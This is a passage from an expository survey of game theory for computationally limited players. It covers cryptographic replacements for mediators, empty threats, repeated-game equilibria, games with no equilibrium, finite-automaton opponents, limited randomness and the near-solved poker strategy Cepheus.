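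Gradwohl and colleagues change the permutation game to show that a computational Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat the second player has no reason to carry out. If both players send the all-zeros string, each gets 2, and if only one does, each gets −2. Otherwise the old payoffs apply. It is still a computational Nash equilibrium for both players to choose randomly among the other strings, which gives the first player about 1 and the second about −1. The first player doesn't send zeros because the second would supposedly respond with another string, leaving both with −2. But a second player who received zeros would get 2 by sending zeros back and −2 otherwise, so the first player should expect zeros in return and send them.

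For ordinary games, the usual remedy is subgame perfection, which requires each player's strategy to be optimal from every position onward, including positions that play never reaches. Efficient players can't meet this requirement. Once the first player has sent f(x), some short program with the right x written into it wins immediately, but no efficient program is optimal for every x. Requiring a strategy to do well in most positions, rather than all, is too weak because it would still allow the bad response to zeros, a message that almost never occurs.

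Gradwohl and colleagues instead allow a player to respond badly unless the response is an empty threat. A player faces an empty threat if it could gain by deviating, given that everyone then responds rationally and without empty threats. The second player's failure to find x is allowed because the first player benefits from it. The definition does exclude refusing to answer zeros with zeros, which is an empty threat. Both players sending zeros is therefore an equilibrium.

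Halpern and colleagues adapt a classical concept called sequential equilibrium, which requires a player to act optimally, given its beliefs, at every set of positions that it can't tell apart. In the commitment game, an efficient second player can't tell commitments to 0 from commitments to 1, so they evaluate its strategy by its average performance over all of them. A program with the right answer to one commitment written into it does well on that one and gains nothing noticeable on average. As with Nash equilibria, they prove that sequential equilibria of the ordinary game carry over to the cryptographic one, provided that players remember what they have seen and done. An analyst can therefore check for empty threats in the small game with envelopes. (Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, use a similar name for a different concept, in which players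 pay for computation.)

Both groups replace the mediator with protocols that punish a cheater by playing whichever Nash equilibrium is worst for it. This threat is credible because no player gains by departing from a Nash equilibrium. In Halpern and colleagues' version, the players number the candidate equilibria. One player commits to a number without revealing it, the other announces a number, the first reveals its own, and the sum determines which equilibrium they play. In Chicken, this is equivalent to tossing a public coin to decide who dares. Each player then gets 3 on average, less than the 3⅓ they get with the mediator, because both protocols can only choose among Nash equilibria.

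Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen show in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that a protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats if and only if each player, whatever the mediator might tell it to do, expects at least as much as in its worst Nash equilibrium. The mediator's plan for Chicken meets this condition, since a player told to chicken out expects a payoff of 2.5 and gets only 1 in its worst equilibrium. They also construct games where the condition fails. Each has only one Nash equilibrium, and both players do better on average under the mediator's plan, but one possible instruction leaves a player expecting less than in the equilibrium. A player given that instruction would quit the protocol, because the only credible punishment is to play the equilibrium, which would make that player better off.

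The better payoffs also seem to require stronger cryptography. Hubáček and colleagues show that players who rely on talk need one-way functions to reach every payoff that comes from choosing among Nash equilibria. To reach every correlated equilibrium payoff beyond those, they need oblivious transfer, a protocol that gives a receiver one of two messages without the sender learning which.

### Finding an equilibrium in a repeated game

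An equilibrium is of little use to efficient players if they can't find it. Repeated games looked promising because of a classical result called the folk theorem. Roughly, when players care enough about the future, they can sustain any average payoffs that coordinated play can produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to. They do this by agreeing on a sequence of moves and punishing anyone who departs from it.

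Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with k + 1 players is as hard as finding one for a single round with k players. An efficient method for repeated games with three or more players would also solve every problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method.

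With three players, punishment is the hard part because two punishers may need to coordinate their random choices without the third player predicting them. Suppose each player picks 0 or 1. The third player gets 0 if the other two pick the same number and it picks the opposite one, and gets 1 otherwise. If the punishers toss separate fair coins, which is the best they can do independently, the third player averages 0.75. If they share one coin toss that the third player can't see, it averages 0.5.

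In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013), the punishers create a substitute for a shared secret coin. The players begin by repeating an agreed sequence of moves. If one of them deviates, the others use public-key encryption to exchange a random seed, encoding the encrypted messages in their moves. From then on, they punish the deviator together, using the seed to generate pseudorandom choices. An efficient deviator sees every move but can't distinguish these choices from those of players with a shared secret coin.

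If secure public-key encryption exists, this gives a polynomial-time method for finding approximate equilibria. The result is consistent with that of Borgs and colleagues, who study a different problem in which players keep no private memory between rounds and equilibria must withstand deviations that need unlimited computation. Halpern and colleagues allow a polynomial amount of memory and consider only efficient deviations. They argue that this is the natural comparison, since the reason to care about finding equilibria quickly is that real players have limited computation.

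Punishing forever may be an empty threat, so Halpern and colleagues also give a version with shorter punishments, which the other players are willing to carry out. The players in that version also change their encryption keys often. Whatever the current secret key is, some possible program has it written in, but that program can't gain much if the key is soon replaced.

### Players above the budget

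These equilibria only have to hold against deviations that take polynomial time. In the three-player game, a player who could break the encryption would learn the seed, predict both punishers, and get a payoff of 1 in every round instead of 0.5, so the punishment would not deter them.

The protocol that replaces the mediator in Chicken can fail even more badly. The Chooser is supposed to pick an encrypted outcome at random, but it has to prove only that it knows which one it picked. If it could break the encryption, it could always pick the outcome in which it dares and the Preparer chickens out. It would then get 5 every time, and the Preparer would get 1 instead of an average of 3⅓. The Preparer could not detect this in a single game, because it would receive a legitimate instruction and a valid proof.

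Unlimited computation would let the second player in the commitment game read the first player's bit and win every time. It wouldn't help the first player, because each commitment opens in only one way and the second player still chooses at random. So if two players with unequal machines use this kind of commitment, the player with the faster machine should be the one that commits.

The definition also does not constrain play at any particular size of game. For example, a program that tries every secret up to size 1,000 would win the single-puzzle game at each of those sizes against a player who outputs random strings. Outputting random strings still counts as an equilibrium, because changes at finitely many sizes don't affect whether the definition is met. Gradwohl and colleagues partly avoid this problem by claiming, for each size, that if no player can break the cryptography with an advantage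 above ε, then no player can gain more than ε by deviating. To apply this claim, someone still has to determine ε for the key the players use.

For the single puzzle, whether random strings are a good approximate equilibrium depends heavily on n. If n is 40, there are about 10¹² strings to try, and a machine that tests 10¹⁸ strings a second finishes in about a microsecond. A player who outputs a random string will almost certainly lose to anyone with such a machine. If n is 128, the same machine will almost certainly fail to solve the puzzle in a year, unless there is a faster method than trying strings one by one. Random strings are then a very good approximate equilibrium for players with a year to spend, but showing this requires an estimate of the best attack on f, which the definition doesn't provide.

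## When does no equilibrium exist?

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one Nash equilibrium, as long as the players can randomize. The theorem assumes that randomizing uses no computation and that each player chooses from a finite list of strategies. Both assumptions can fail under a computational budget, because drawing random bits uses part of the budget and there are infinitely many programs to choose from. Some games then have no equilibrium, not even an approximate one.

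### When randomizing has a price

Halpern and Pass illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, in which the winner takes 1 from the loser. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Their version subtracts 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that randomizes, but nothing for using one that always plays the same move.

No pair of programs is an equilibrium. Before the charge for randomizing, a randomizing program's payoff is an average of the payoffs from the moves it might choose. Its player could do at least as well by always playing the best of those moves, and would also avoid the charge, so neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one isn't winning and could win by switching.

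The same argument works for any positive charge, but the size of the charge matters in practice. If both players randomize evenly and the charge is c, neither can gain more than c by switching to a fixed move. When c = 1, that is as much as winning a round, but when c = 0.001, a player might not bother to switch.

An equilibrium may not exist even when randomizing carries no special penalty. In another version, Halpern and Pass penalize only the computation steps after the first 10,000. A program that tosses at most 10,000 fair coins can produce only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and 1/3 is not one of them. But it can come extremely close by tossing two coins and playing rock on heads-heads, paper on heads-tails and scissors on tails-heads. After two tails it tosses again, and if all 10,000 tosses come up tails it plays rock. An opponent who always plays paper wins an average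 of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ per game against this program. The game therefore has no exact equilibrium, although the difference is too small for anyone to notice.

A game in which randomizing takes effort can still have an equilibrium if predicting takes effort too. Professional tennis players switch the side they serve to more often than they would if they chose at random. Halpern and Pass suggest that both randomizing well and finding the pattern in an opponent's serves take concentration. If finding the pattern takes more effort than it is worth, a slightly predictable server and a receiver who doesn't try to predict can be in equilibrium.

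### One more puzzle

Halpern and colleagues prove two theorems about games without equilibria. For polynomial-time players, they adapt a game in which both players name an integer and the larger integer wins. The original game has no equilibrium because a player can always name a larger number. In their version, larger numbers require more computation.

The game of size n has about log₂ n puzzles. In puzzle i, both players see f(x), where f is a one-way function and x is a random string of i·log₂ n bits, and they try to find a string that f maps to the same value. Each player tries to solve more puzzles than the other. Trying every string takes about nⁱ attempts for puzzle i. For n = 1,024, the puzzles use strings of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 bits, and trying every string takes about a thousand attempts for the first puzzle, a million for the second and a billion for the third.

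If nothing beats trying every string, a program that runs for about n³ steps solves about three puzzles and one that runs for about n⁴ steps solves about four. Both run in polynomial time, so both are allowed. The proof makes this precise:

1. Assume that f resists even exponential attacks. On strings of k bits, a program that runs for at most 2^(k/30) steps succeeds with probability below 2^(−k/10).
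2. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and both run in at most nʳ steps. By the assumption, they have almost no chance of solving any puzzle beyond number 60r.
3. A program that tries every string can solve the first 60r + 1 puzzles in about n^(60r+2) steps, which is still polynomial.
4. A player who isn't ahead can switch to this program and gain almost 1, so the two programs were not in equilibrium.

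For any ε, Halpern and colleagues can construct a game of this kind with no ε-Nash equilibrium. The single-puzzle game in the previous section has an equilibrium because no efficient program makes progress on the puzzle, whereas here some efficient program can always solve the next puzzle.

The assumption about f is stronger than the existence of one-way functions, and the theorem describes what happens as the games grow, not any particular contest. Even for r = 1, the argument needs 61 puzzles, so n must exceed 10¹⁸. At any given size there are finitely many puzzles, and a player with enough time can solve them all. *On the existence of Nash Equilibrium in games with resource-bounded players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2019), a later version of the paper, adds that every sequence of games like this has an ε-Nash equilibrium if the players can use any program, however slow.

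Halpern and colleagues see a similar arms race in Bitcoin, whose miners earn money by solving cryptographic puzzles. Miners keep buying better machines to stay ahead of one another, but the system makes the puzzles harder as hardware improves, so the average time to solve one stays constant.

### A step that wins a bonus

In the race over puzzles, players can always choose a slower program. Halpern and colleagues' other theorem shows that a game can lack an equilibrium even without this option, under a fixed cap of T steps and with only finitely many programs.

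Each player's program first outputs a bit for a round of matching pennies. It then uses its remaining steps to print as many characters as it can, and the player who prints more wins a bonus of 1 from the other. Outputting a bit and printing a character each take one step, and drawing a random bit takes at least one.

Suppose T is 10. A program with a fixed bit has nine steps left for printing, while one that tosses a coin has at most eight. If both players toss coins, they break even on average, and either can gain 1 by switching to a fixed bit and winning the bonus. If only one player tosses a coin, that player loses the bonus, but could tie for it by switching to the fixed bit that beats the opponent's. If neither tosses a coin, one of them loses the matching-pennies round and could win it by changing its bit. In every case, at least one player can gain at least 1 by switching, so the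 game has no ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 1.

Nash's theorem doesn't apply because it requires a mixture of best replies to also be a best reply. Here the program has to do the mixing itself, which uses a step it needs for printing.

The example depends on a single step deciding a prize as large as the rest of the game. If the bonus were proportional to the difference in the number of characters printed, say 1/T per extra character, two coin-tossing players could gain only 1/T by switching, so for T = 1,000,000 they would be in a very good approximate equilibrium. The theorem is therefore most relevant to contests that give the whole prize to whoever is slightly faster.

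### Players who repeat themselves

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, ask whether AI agents with the same information would trade with each other, and they interpret an equilibrium as the absence of trade. In their model, each player commits to an endless sequence of moves that eventually repeats a cycle, and receives its long-run average payoff. They measure computing power by cycle length, so a player with power τ must use a cycle of exactly τ moves.

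In matching pennies, two players whose cycles have the same length can't be in equilibrium. Each move in one cycle always meets the same move in the other, so either player could choose a cycle that wins every round. At least one player averages 0 or less, and it could raise that average by at least 1 by switching.

Now suppose one player has a cycle of 100 moves and the other a cycle of 101. These numbers have no common divisor above 1, so over 10,100 rounds every position in one cycle meets every position in the other exactly once, and only the proportion of heads in each cycle matters. The player with 100 moves can use 50 heads and 50 tails, which leaves its opponent nothing to exploit. The other player can't split 101 moves evenly, but it can use 51 heads and 50 tails. The first player's best response is then to always show the more profitable side, which gains 51/101 − 50/101 = 1/101.

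The table gives the largest gain still available to either player when both have chosen the most stable pair of cycles. (Li and Deng count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, which halves these figures.)

| Cycle lengths | Largest remaining gain |
|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1 |
| 100 and 101 | 1/101 |
| 100 and 200 | at least 2/3 |
| 100 and 201 | 1/201 |
| Any length up to 100 and any up to 101 | at least 2/3 |

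In the last row, players can feign weakness by using shorter cycles than they could. Take any pair of cycles, and let v be the average payoff of the player with the longer one (or of either player, if they are equal). That player can switch to a cycle of its opponent's length that wins every round, which gains 1 − v. The opponent can reverse all its own moves, which changes its payoff from −v to v and gains 2v. If v is below 1/3, the first gain is above 2/3, and otherwise the second is at least 2/3. Some player can therefore always gain at least 2/3 by switching, so matching pennies has no equilibrium, or anything close to one, whatever the maximum lengths are.

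Li and Deng conclude that slightly different agents reach a stable outcome, while identical ones may not. This seems to have little to do with computing power. In the table, doubling one player's cycle from 100 moves to 200 leaves the game unstable, while lengthening it to 101 almost stabilizes it. Li and Deng prove in an appendix that stability depends on the size of the greatest common divisor of the two cycle lengths relative to the lengths themselves. More computing power also normally gives a player more options, but a player who must use all 101 moves can't use a 100-move cycle.

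Li and Deng use cycles because a program with finite memory and no random bits must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But a program with 128 bits of memory has about 10³⁸ possible states, so it may not repeat itself within any time that matters. Two such programs could have cycles of the same length, and a perfect reply to each would exist, but a player would have to predict its opponent to find it. Li and Deng set aside true randomness because AI agents usually use pseudorandom numbers, which are predictable once the seed is fixed. But an opponent who doesn't know the seed and can't find it in time still can't predict them. The model fits players who know each other's whole pattern in advance better than it fits players with limited computation.

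### What brings equilibria back

Halpern and Pass prove that their games with costly computation have an equilibrium if randomizing adds no cost, meaning that a mixture of programs costs the average of what its parts cost. They also assume that the players choose among finitely many programs that don't randomize, and that the payoffs and probabilities are computable. Rock-paper-scissors with a charge for randomizing violates the condition on mixtures.

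Some games have equilibria only at irrational probabilities, and the proof has to handle them. A program can choose with such probabilities by tossing a coin to generate the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1 until the digits determine which interval the number falls in. For three equal intervals this usually takes a few tosses, but there is no limit on how many it might take, so a cap of 10,000 free steps wasn't enough.

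The assumption that randomizing takes no computation is less demanding under an interpretation that Halpern and Pass take from the economist Robert Aumann. Each player uses a fixed program, and the probabilities describe the other players' beliefs about which program it is. No player then has to randomize, but the beliefs still have to be correct.

Players with some free random bits, but too few for an exact equilibrium, may still come close to one. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, study n rounds between players who each have (1 − γ)n random bits, so with 90 bits for 100 rounds, γ is 0.1. No exact equilibrium exists, because a player with unlimited computation can win an average of at least γ per round. This player lists every sequence of moves that the opponent's random bits could produce, plays against the majority in each round, and crosses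 out the sequences that turn out wrong. When the remaining sequences are evenly divided on the next move, the player wins nothing on average but learns one bit about the opponent's sequence. When they all agree, the player learns nothing but wins 1. In every case, the expected winnings plus the bits learned add up to at least 1 per round. There are only 90 bits to learn, so the player must win at least 10 on average over the 100 rounds. Either player could switch to this strategy, and because their winnings sum to zero, at least one of them would always gain by doing so.

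They can still reach a γ-Nash equilibrium by playing randomly until their coins run out and then following a fixed pattern. If one-way functions exist, polynomial-time players can do much better, because a short random seed replaces most of the coins. Budinich and Fortnow show that the converse also holds. According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient player with even one random bit fewer than the number of rounds loses a noticeable amount to some efficient opponent.

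### Making time expensive

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) restores equilibria by shrinking each player's payoff as that player computes. A program that runs for t steps keeps a fraction (1 − δ)ᵗ of its payoff. The discount rate δ depends on both the player's patience and the speed of its machine. If a payoff halves every second, δ is roughly 10⁻⁶ for a machine running a million steps a second and 10⁻¹² for one running a trillion.

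Suppose the players name integers and the larger one earns $100, with $50 each for a tie. With a discount rate of δ = 10⁻⁶, a player who wins after a million steps keeps about $37, and one who wins after ten million steps keeps less than a cent. Very slow programs are therefore almost worthless, and ignoring them leaves a finite game, to which Nash's theorem applies. Fortnow and Santhanam use this argument to prove that every two-player game with bounded payoffs has an approximate equilibrium for any discount rates, even if each player can choose among infinitely many moves.

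If the payoffs are also computable, there is a single pair of programs for which any gain a player makes by switching to another fixed program vanishes as both discount rates approach 0. Such a pair is called a uniform equilibrium. In the integer game, every uniform equilibrium drives both payoffs toward 0, because the players spend so long outdoing each other that there is nothing left to win.

Discounting would also end the race over puzzles. Suppose n = 1,024, the discount rate is 10⁻¹⁰, and each attempt counts as one step. The billion attempts for the third puzzle would reduce a player's payoff by about 10%, and the trillion for the fourth would eliminate practically all of it, so neither player would try the fourth. If their machines were a thousand times faster, both players would try it.

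Discounting also makes randomizing less of a problem. At δ = 10⁻⁶, a few coin tosses reduce a payoff by a few millionths. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that every Nash equilibrium of a finite game carries over to the discounted game in the limit. They prefer discounting to a fixed cap because under a cap of 100 seconds, a player who needs 101 gets nothing.

Discounting also changes the outcome of a game in which Alice names a number and Bob wins if he factors it. Without discounting, Bob always wins. Suppose Bob's discount rate is Alice's raised to some fixed power above 1, so he is more patient than she is. If factoring is hard on average, there is a uniform equilibrium in which Alice names a long random number and Bob gives up at once. If efficient programs can factor almost all the numbers Alice could quickly generate, and Bob is patient enough to run them, he wins in every uniform equilibrium.

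An equilibrium may not exist if payoffs are unbounded, even when each step of computation discounts the payoff. Suppose a player earns 2ⁱ for naming the integer i. Writing one more binary digit about doubles i, which roughly squares the payoff, while the discount for the extra step stays the same. At any discount rate, the player can therefore always do better by writing more digits, so no choice is optimal.

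### Is any program still optimal?

In rock-paper-scissors with a charge and in the game with a printing bonus, there is a best reply to every opponent, but no two programs are best replies to each other. A designer who knows the opponent's program, or how likely each possible program is, can still look for a bounded optimal one. In the race over puzzles, there may be no best reply at all. Halpern and colleagues point out that such games often lack one because a player can keep improving its payoff by running longer. A designer can then only fix a limit, such as n³ steps, and look for the best program within it.

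A player who knows nothing about its opponent can compare worst cases instead. If randomizing in rock-paper-scissors reduces a player's payoff by 0.1, a player who randomizes evenly can expect −0.1 against any opponent, while a player who always makes the same move might lose 1 every time. This comparison doesn't help in the ten-step game, because a coin-tossing program may lose the bonus, a program that outputs a fixed bit may lose the matching-pennies round, and both have a worst expected payoff of −1. In an ordinary zero-sum game, the amounts that the two players can guarantee add up to 0. Here they add up to −2, so the game has no value in the usual sense.

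Halpern and Pass leave open what should replace Nash equilibrium in such games. One candidate they mention is rationalizability, which requires a strategy to be a best reply to some reasonable belief about what the others will do. In rock-paper-scissors with a charge of 0.1 for randomizing, all three moves qualify, since each is the best reply to an opponent who seems likely to play the move it beats. Randomizing doesn't qualify, because some fixed move does better under any given belief, even though randomizing evenly has the best worst case.

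## How much more computation does an opponent need to win?

Even when a game has no equilibrium, we can ask how much stronger an opponent must be to exploit a player's limits. For players with limited memory, theorists have an almost complete answer. In repeated matching pennies, an opponent needs exponentially more memory states than the player to exploit a strategy that the player chose at random and kept secret. In experiments, however, researchers have beaten some of the strongest Go programs with attackers that used a fraction of those programs' computation, because the programs make mistakes that a modest search can find.

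### A secret written into the program

*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) studies players who must use finite automata, the machines Neyman had used to obtain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Two automata repeat a zero-sum game forever, and each player receives its average payoff per round. Players may choose their automata at random before play begins, but the automata themselves are deterministic.

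Suppose the player's automaton has n states and the opponent's has m. If m grows more slowly than exponentially in n, as any polynomial does, the opponent's advantage vanishes as n grows, and the player's payoff approaches the value of a single round. If m is large enough, the opponent can hold the player to its pure maximin payoff (−1 in matching pennies), which is what the player would get if the opponent foresaw every move.

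To defend itself, the player tosses a fair coin n times and builds an automaton that plays the resulting n moves in order and repeats them forever, whatever the opponent does. This automaton needs only n states because its program contains the sequence. An opponent that learned the sequence would win every later round, but it would have to hold what it learned in memory. An automaton's current state is its only record of the past, so the opponent needs 2ⁿ states to remember which of the 2ⁿ possible sequences it has seen.

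For matching pennies, the proof runs as follows:

1. Divide the game into blocks of n rounds, so that the player shows its whole sequence once in each block.
2. Suppose the opponent begins a block in some state fixed in advance. Its moves then depend only on that state and on the coin tosses it has already seen, so it wins each round with probability one half.
3. The chance that such an opponent averages at least g per round over the block is at most e^(−g²n/2).
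4. After the first block, the opponent's starting state may depend on the sequence. But it has only m states to start from, so the chance that the sequence does this badly against any of them is at most m·e^(−g²n/2).
5. The opponent's expected average is therefore at most g + m·e^(−g²n/2). If m grows more slowly than exponentially, the second term vanishes for every fixed g.

With n = 10,000 and an opponent of n² = 10⁸ states, the opponent averages at most about 0.072 per round. With a million states against 10¹², the limit is about 0.009. The bound is weak for small automata, and with 50 states against 2,500 it is 0.70.

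### Beating every small automaton

An opponent with enough states can win by guessing and checking. It lists every automaton the player might be using, assumes the player has the first one, and plays the reply that would win every round against it. A loss proves the assumption wrong, and the opponent moves to the next automaton on the list. Eventually, one of these replies wins every round from then on.

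In matching pennies, also called odds and evens, there are n^(2n+1)·2ⁿ automata with n states, or about 10²⁴ for n = 10, and the opponent may need n states for each. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, found a much smaller automaton that wins. Once the opponent wins every round, the player's reactions to other results no longer matter. The opponent therefore has to predict only the moves the player makes while losing, and an n-state automaton can produce at most 2ⁿ⁺¹·n different sequences of such moves.

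Trying the patterns one after another can fail, because the opponent might start the right pattern at the wrong moment. Makarov therefore gives the opponent many copies of each pattern and proves that some ordering of the copies beats every n-state automaton, but doesn't identify that ordering.

He also shows that a much smaller automaton can't do it. Suppose the player repeats a loop of 10 moves. An opponent that wins forever must produce the same loop. While it is winning, each of its states leads to only one other, so the loops it uses against different players can't share states. There are 99 loops of length 10, counting rotations as the same and leaving out repetitions of shorter loops. Each needs 10 states, so the opponent needs at least 990.

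| | n = 10 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| States the opponent needs, at least | 990 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| States that suffice, by Makarov's proof | about 10⁹ | about 10²⁴ |
| States that suffice, by Ben-Porath's proof | about 10²⁵ | about 10¹⁸⁸ |

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found exactly how fast an opponent's number of states must grow for it to predict, in effect, every move the player makes. In matching pennies against a player with n states, an opponent with 2.001ⁿ states drives the player's payoff to −1 as n grows. With 1.999ⁿ states, the payoff stays slightly above −1, so it does not drop suddenly at 2ⁿ.

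For games with more moves, the base of the exponential is the smaller of the player's and the opponent's numbers of moves. If the player has ten moves and the opponent has two, about 2ⁿ states are enough, because the opponent only has to know which of its two replies is better. A number of states that grows at this rate is enough for any payoffs, and some games need fewer.

Smaller opponents can still win something. Neyman and Spencer use Neyman's result that an opponent with 2^(θn) states can have, roughly, at most θ bits of information about each move. Predicting a fair coin correctly a fraction q of the time takes at least 1 + q·log₂ q + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q) bits per toss. Together, these bounds give the following limits for large n.

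| Opponent's states | Correct predictions, at most | Average winnings per round, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(n/10) | 68% | 0.37 |
| 2^(n/2) | 89% | 0.78 |
| 1.999ⁿ | 99.995% | 0.9999 |

The exact winnings between the two extremes were an open problem when Neyman and Spencer wrote.

### Memory, time and random bits

The opponent's task is easier than the number of states makes it look. A machine with b bits of memory has 2ᵇ states, so 50 states fit in 6 bits and 10²⁴ states fit in 80. If the player repeats a random loop of 50 moves, a program that stores the last 50 moves and predicts that they will repeat will win every round after the first 50. To prevent this, the player needs a loop too long for the opponent to store.

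A player with 128 bits of memory has enough states for such a loop, but it would have to toss about 10³⁸ coins and write all the results into its program. Ben-Porath's model counts only states, not coin tosses or program length. He suggests thinking of players with unlimited abilities who must act through limited devices.

The model also ignores how long the opponent takes to win. With n = 10, the guess-and-check method could lose about 10²⁴ rounds first. *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) studies an opponent with no limit on its strategies. According to Neyman and Spencer, this opponent can hold the player to its pure maximin payoff if the game lasts much longer than n log n rounds. Neyman conjectured that the opponent gains nothing in much shorter games. The n log n threshold makes sense because describing an n-state automaton takes about n log n bits,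 and each round of matching pennies reveals at most one bit. Even an opponent with unlimited computation therefore has to observe enough moves.

### How many coins does a player need?

If we measure a player's budget in random bits instead of states, an unlimited opponent is much harder to defend against. In Budinich and Fortnow's analysis, a player with 90 random bits for 100 rounds of matching pennies loses at least 0.1 per round to such an opponent. A player with less than one random bit per round still has to decide how to spread its randomness across the rounds.

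*Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) analyzes this problem for zero-sum games in general. It measures randomness by entropy, the average number of fair coin tosses a random choice is worth. The answer depends on the most a player can guarantee in one round with a given amount of entropy. In matching pennies, a coin that lands heads 68% of the time has an entropy of about 0.9 bits, and a player who uses it every round can lose 0.37 per round. Tossing a fair coin in nine rounds out of ten and playing a fixed move in the tenth uses the same entropy but loses at most 0.1 per round on average. By Budinich and Fortnow's result, no other plan does better. So a player short of randomness should be completely unpredictable in as many rounds as possible, even if that makes the other rounds predictable.

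If one-way functions exist, a player needs far fewer random bits against an efficient opponent than against an unlimited one. Budinich and Fortnow's unlimited opponent has to count how many of the player's possible random strings fit the moves so far and would make the player choose heads next. This is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, and no known method does that efficiently. Under the same assumption, a pseudorandom generator can produce the player's moves for n rounds from a seed of only n^δ random bits, for any δ above 0, when n is large. With δ = 1/2, a million rounds would take about a thousand bits.

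The seed can be even shorter if the opponent has a fixed time limit. A seed of 6·log₂ n bits has n⁶ possible values, so an opponent limited to n³ steps could not try them all, though one that can take n⁶ steps or somewhat more could. Under a stronger hardness assumption, Budinich and Fortnow prove that a player needs only a number of random bits proportional to log n. The player replaces the missing randomness with extra computation, and it has to run longer than its opponent to stretch the seed, so this does not work if the opponent has the faster machine.

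An impatient player also needs fewer coin tosses. If the payoff in round t counts as 0.99ᵗ, all rounds after the first 917 are worth less than 0.01 in total. A player willing to risk that much can toss 917 coins and then follow a fixed pattern forever, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* extends Budinich and Fortnow's results from the number of coins to entropy, and from matching pennies to other zero-sum games. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can gradually reconstruct the player's few random bits and then play a best reply. The paper leaves open how much the opponent can win this way.

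### Coins that no opponent can predict

A player with fresh, private coins for every round can secure the value of the game without estimating its opponent's power. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* states von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem as "playing first and revealing one's mixed strategy is not a disadvantage". The opponent may know the player's program and every probability in it, as long as it can't see the result of each coin toss before it moves.

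In matching pennies, an automaton with a single state and a fair coin has an expected payoff of 0 against any opponent, however many states or steps the opponent uses. A player who uses pseudorandom bits instead has this protection only against efficient opponents, just as a stream cipher, unlike a one-time pad, is secure only against efficient attackers.

Tossing fair coins keeps a player from losing on average, but the player also averages 0 against an opponent who always shows heads, whom it could beat every round. The player must also know the right probabilities, which are obvious in matching pennies but take a great deal of computation to find in most games.

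### A nearly unexploitable poker player

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and a strategy needs a set of probabilities for each. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a strategy called Cepheus, first announced in 2015.

The algorithm CFR+ computed the strategy by self-play. At each decision point, it keeps a running score for every move, which measures how much better that move would have done than the strategy's actual choices. It resets negative scores to zero and chooses moves with probabilities proportional to their scores. The computation went through the whole game 1,579 times and took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, or about 900 years of work for a single core.

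Poker players measure stakes in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues calculated this figure by working out the best possible reply, so it limits the average winnings of every opponent, however powerful. (It assumes that the opponent can't predict Cepheus's random choices.)

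"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calls the game "essentially" solved because a human lifetime isn't long enough to show that the strategy is imperfect. Someone who played the best possible reply for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. This person would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but luck produces a standard deviation of about 39,000, so the chance of finishing behind is about 6%. A flaw would have to be worth slightly more than 0.001 big blinds per hand for the player to be 95% sure of detecting it in that time.

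The word "essentially" therefore refers to a human budget. A program that played a million hands a second would finish those 61 million hands in about a minute and could detect the flaw within a few more minutes. It still couldn't win more than 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average.

In 2019, Gabriele Farina and colleagues pointed out a gap in the proof that CFR+ works. The proof relied on a standard theorem that doesn't apply when an algorithm updates the two players in turn, as CFR+ does. A revised version of *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) discusses their criticism, repairs the proof and recovers the original bound. The gap didn't affect the result for Cepheus, because Bowling and colleagues had measured the finished strategy directly.

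The work on Cepheus also showed that results in ordinary matches are a poor measure of exploitability. The table lists losses for programs from earlier years, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to the best possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 27 | 298 |
| Polaris 2008 | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8 | 106 |
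| CFR-BR 2012 | 9 | 37 |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable. Cepheus doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it wins only what they lose through their errors, while a best reply is designed to win as much as possible from those errors.

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, was too large for this calculation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) used a method that needs less computation and finds a good reply, but not necessarily the best one. It showed that every program tested, including two of the top three in that year's computer poker competition, could lose more than the 0.75 big blinds per hand that a player loses on average in forced bets by always folding. Programs that saved computation by treating similar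 hands as identical could lose more than 3 big blinds per hand. In 2018 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Libratus had beaten top professionals at no-limit hold'em, but a match against professionals doesn't measure exploitability.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

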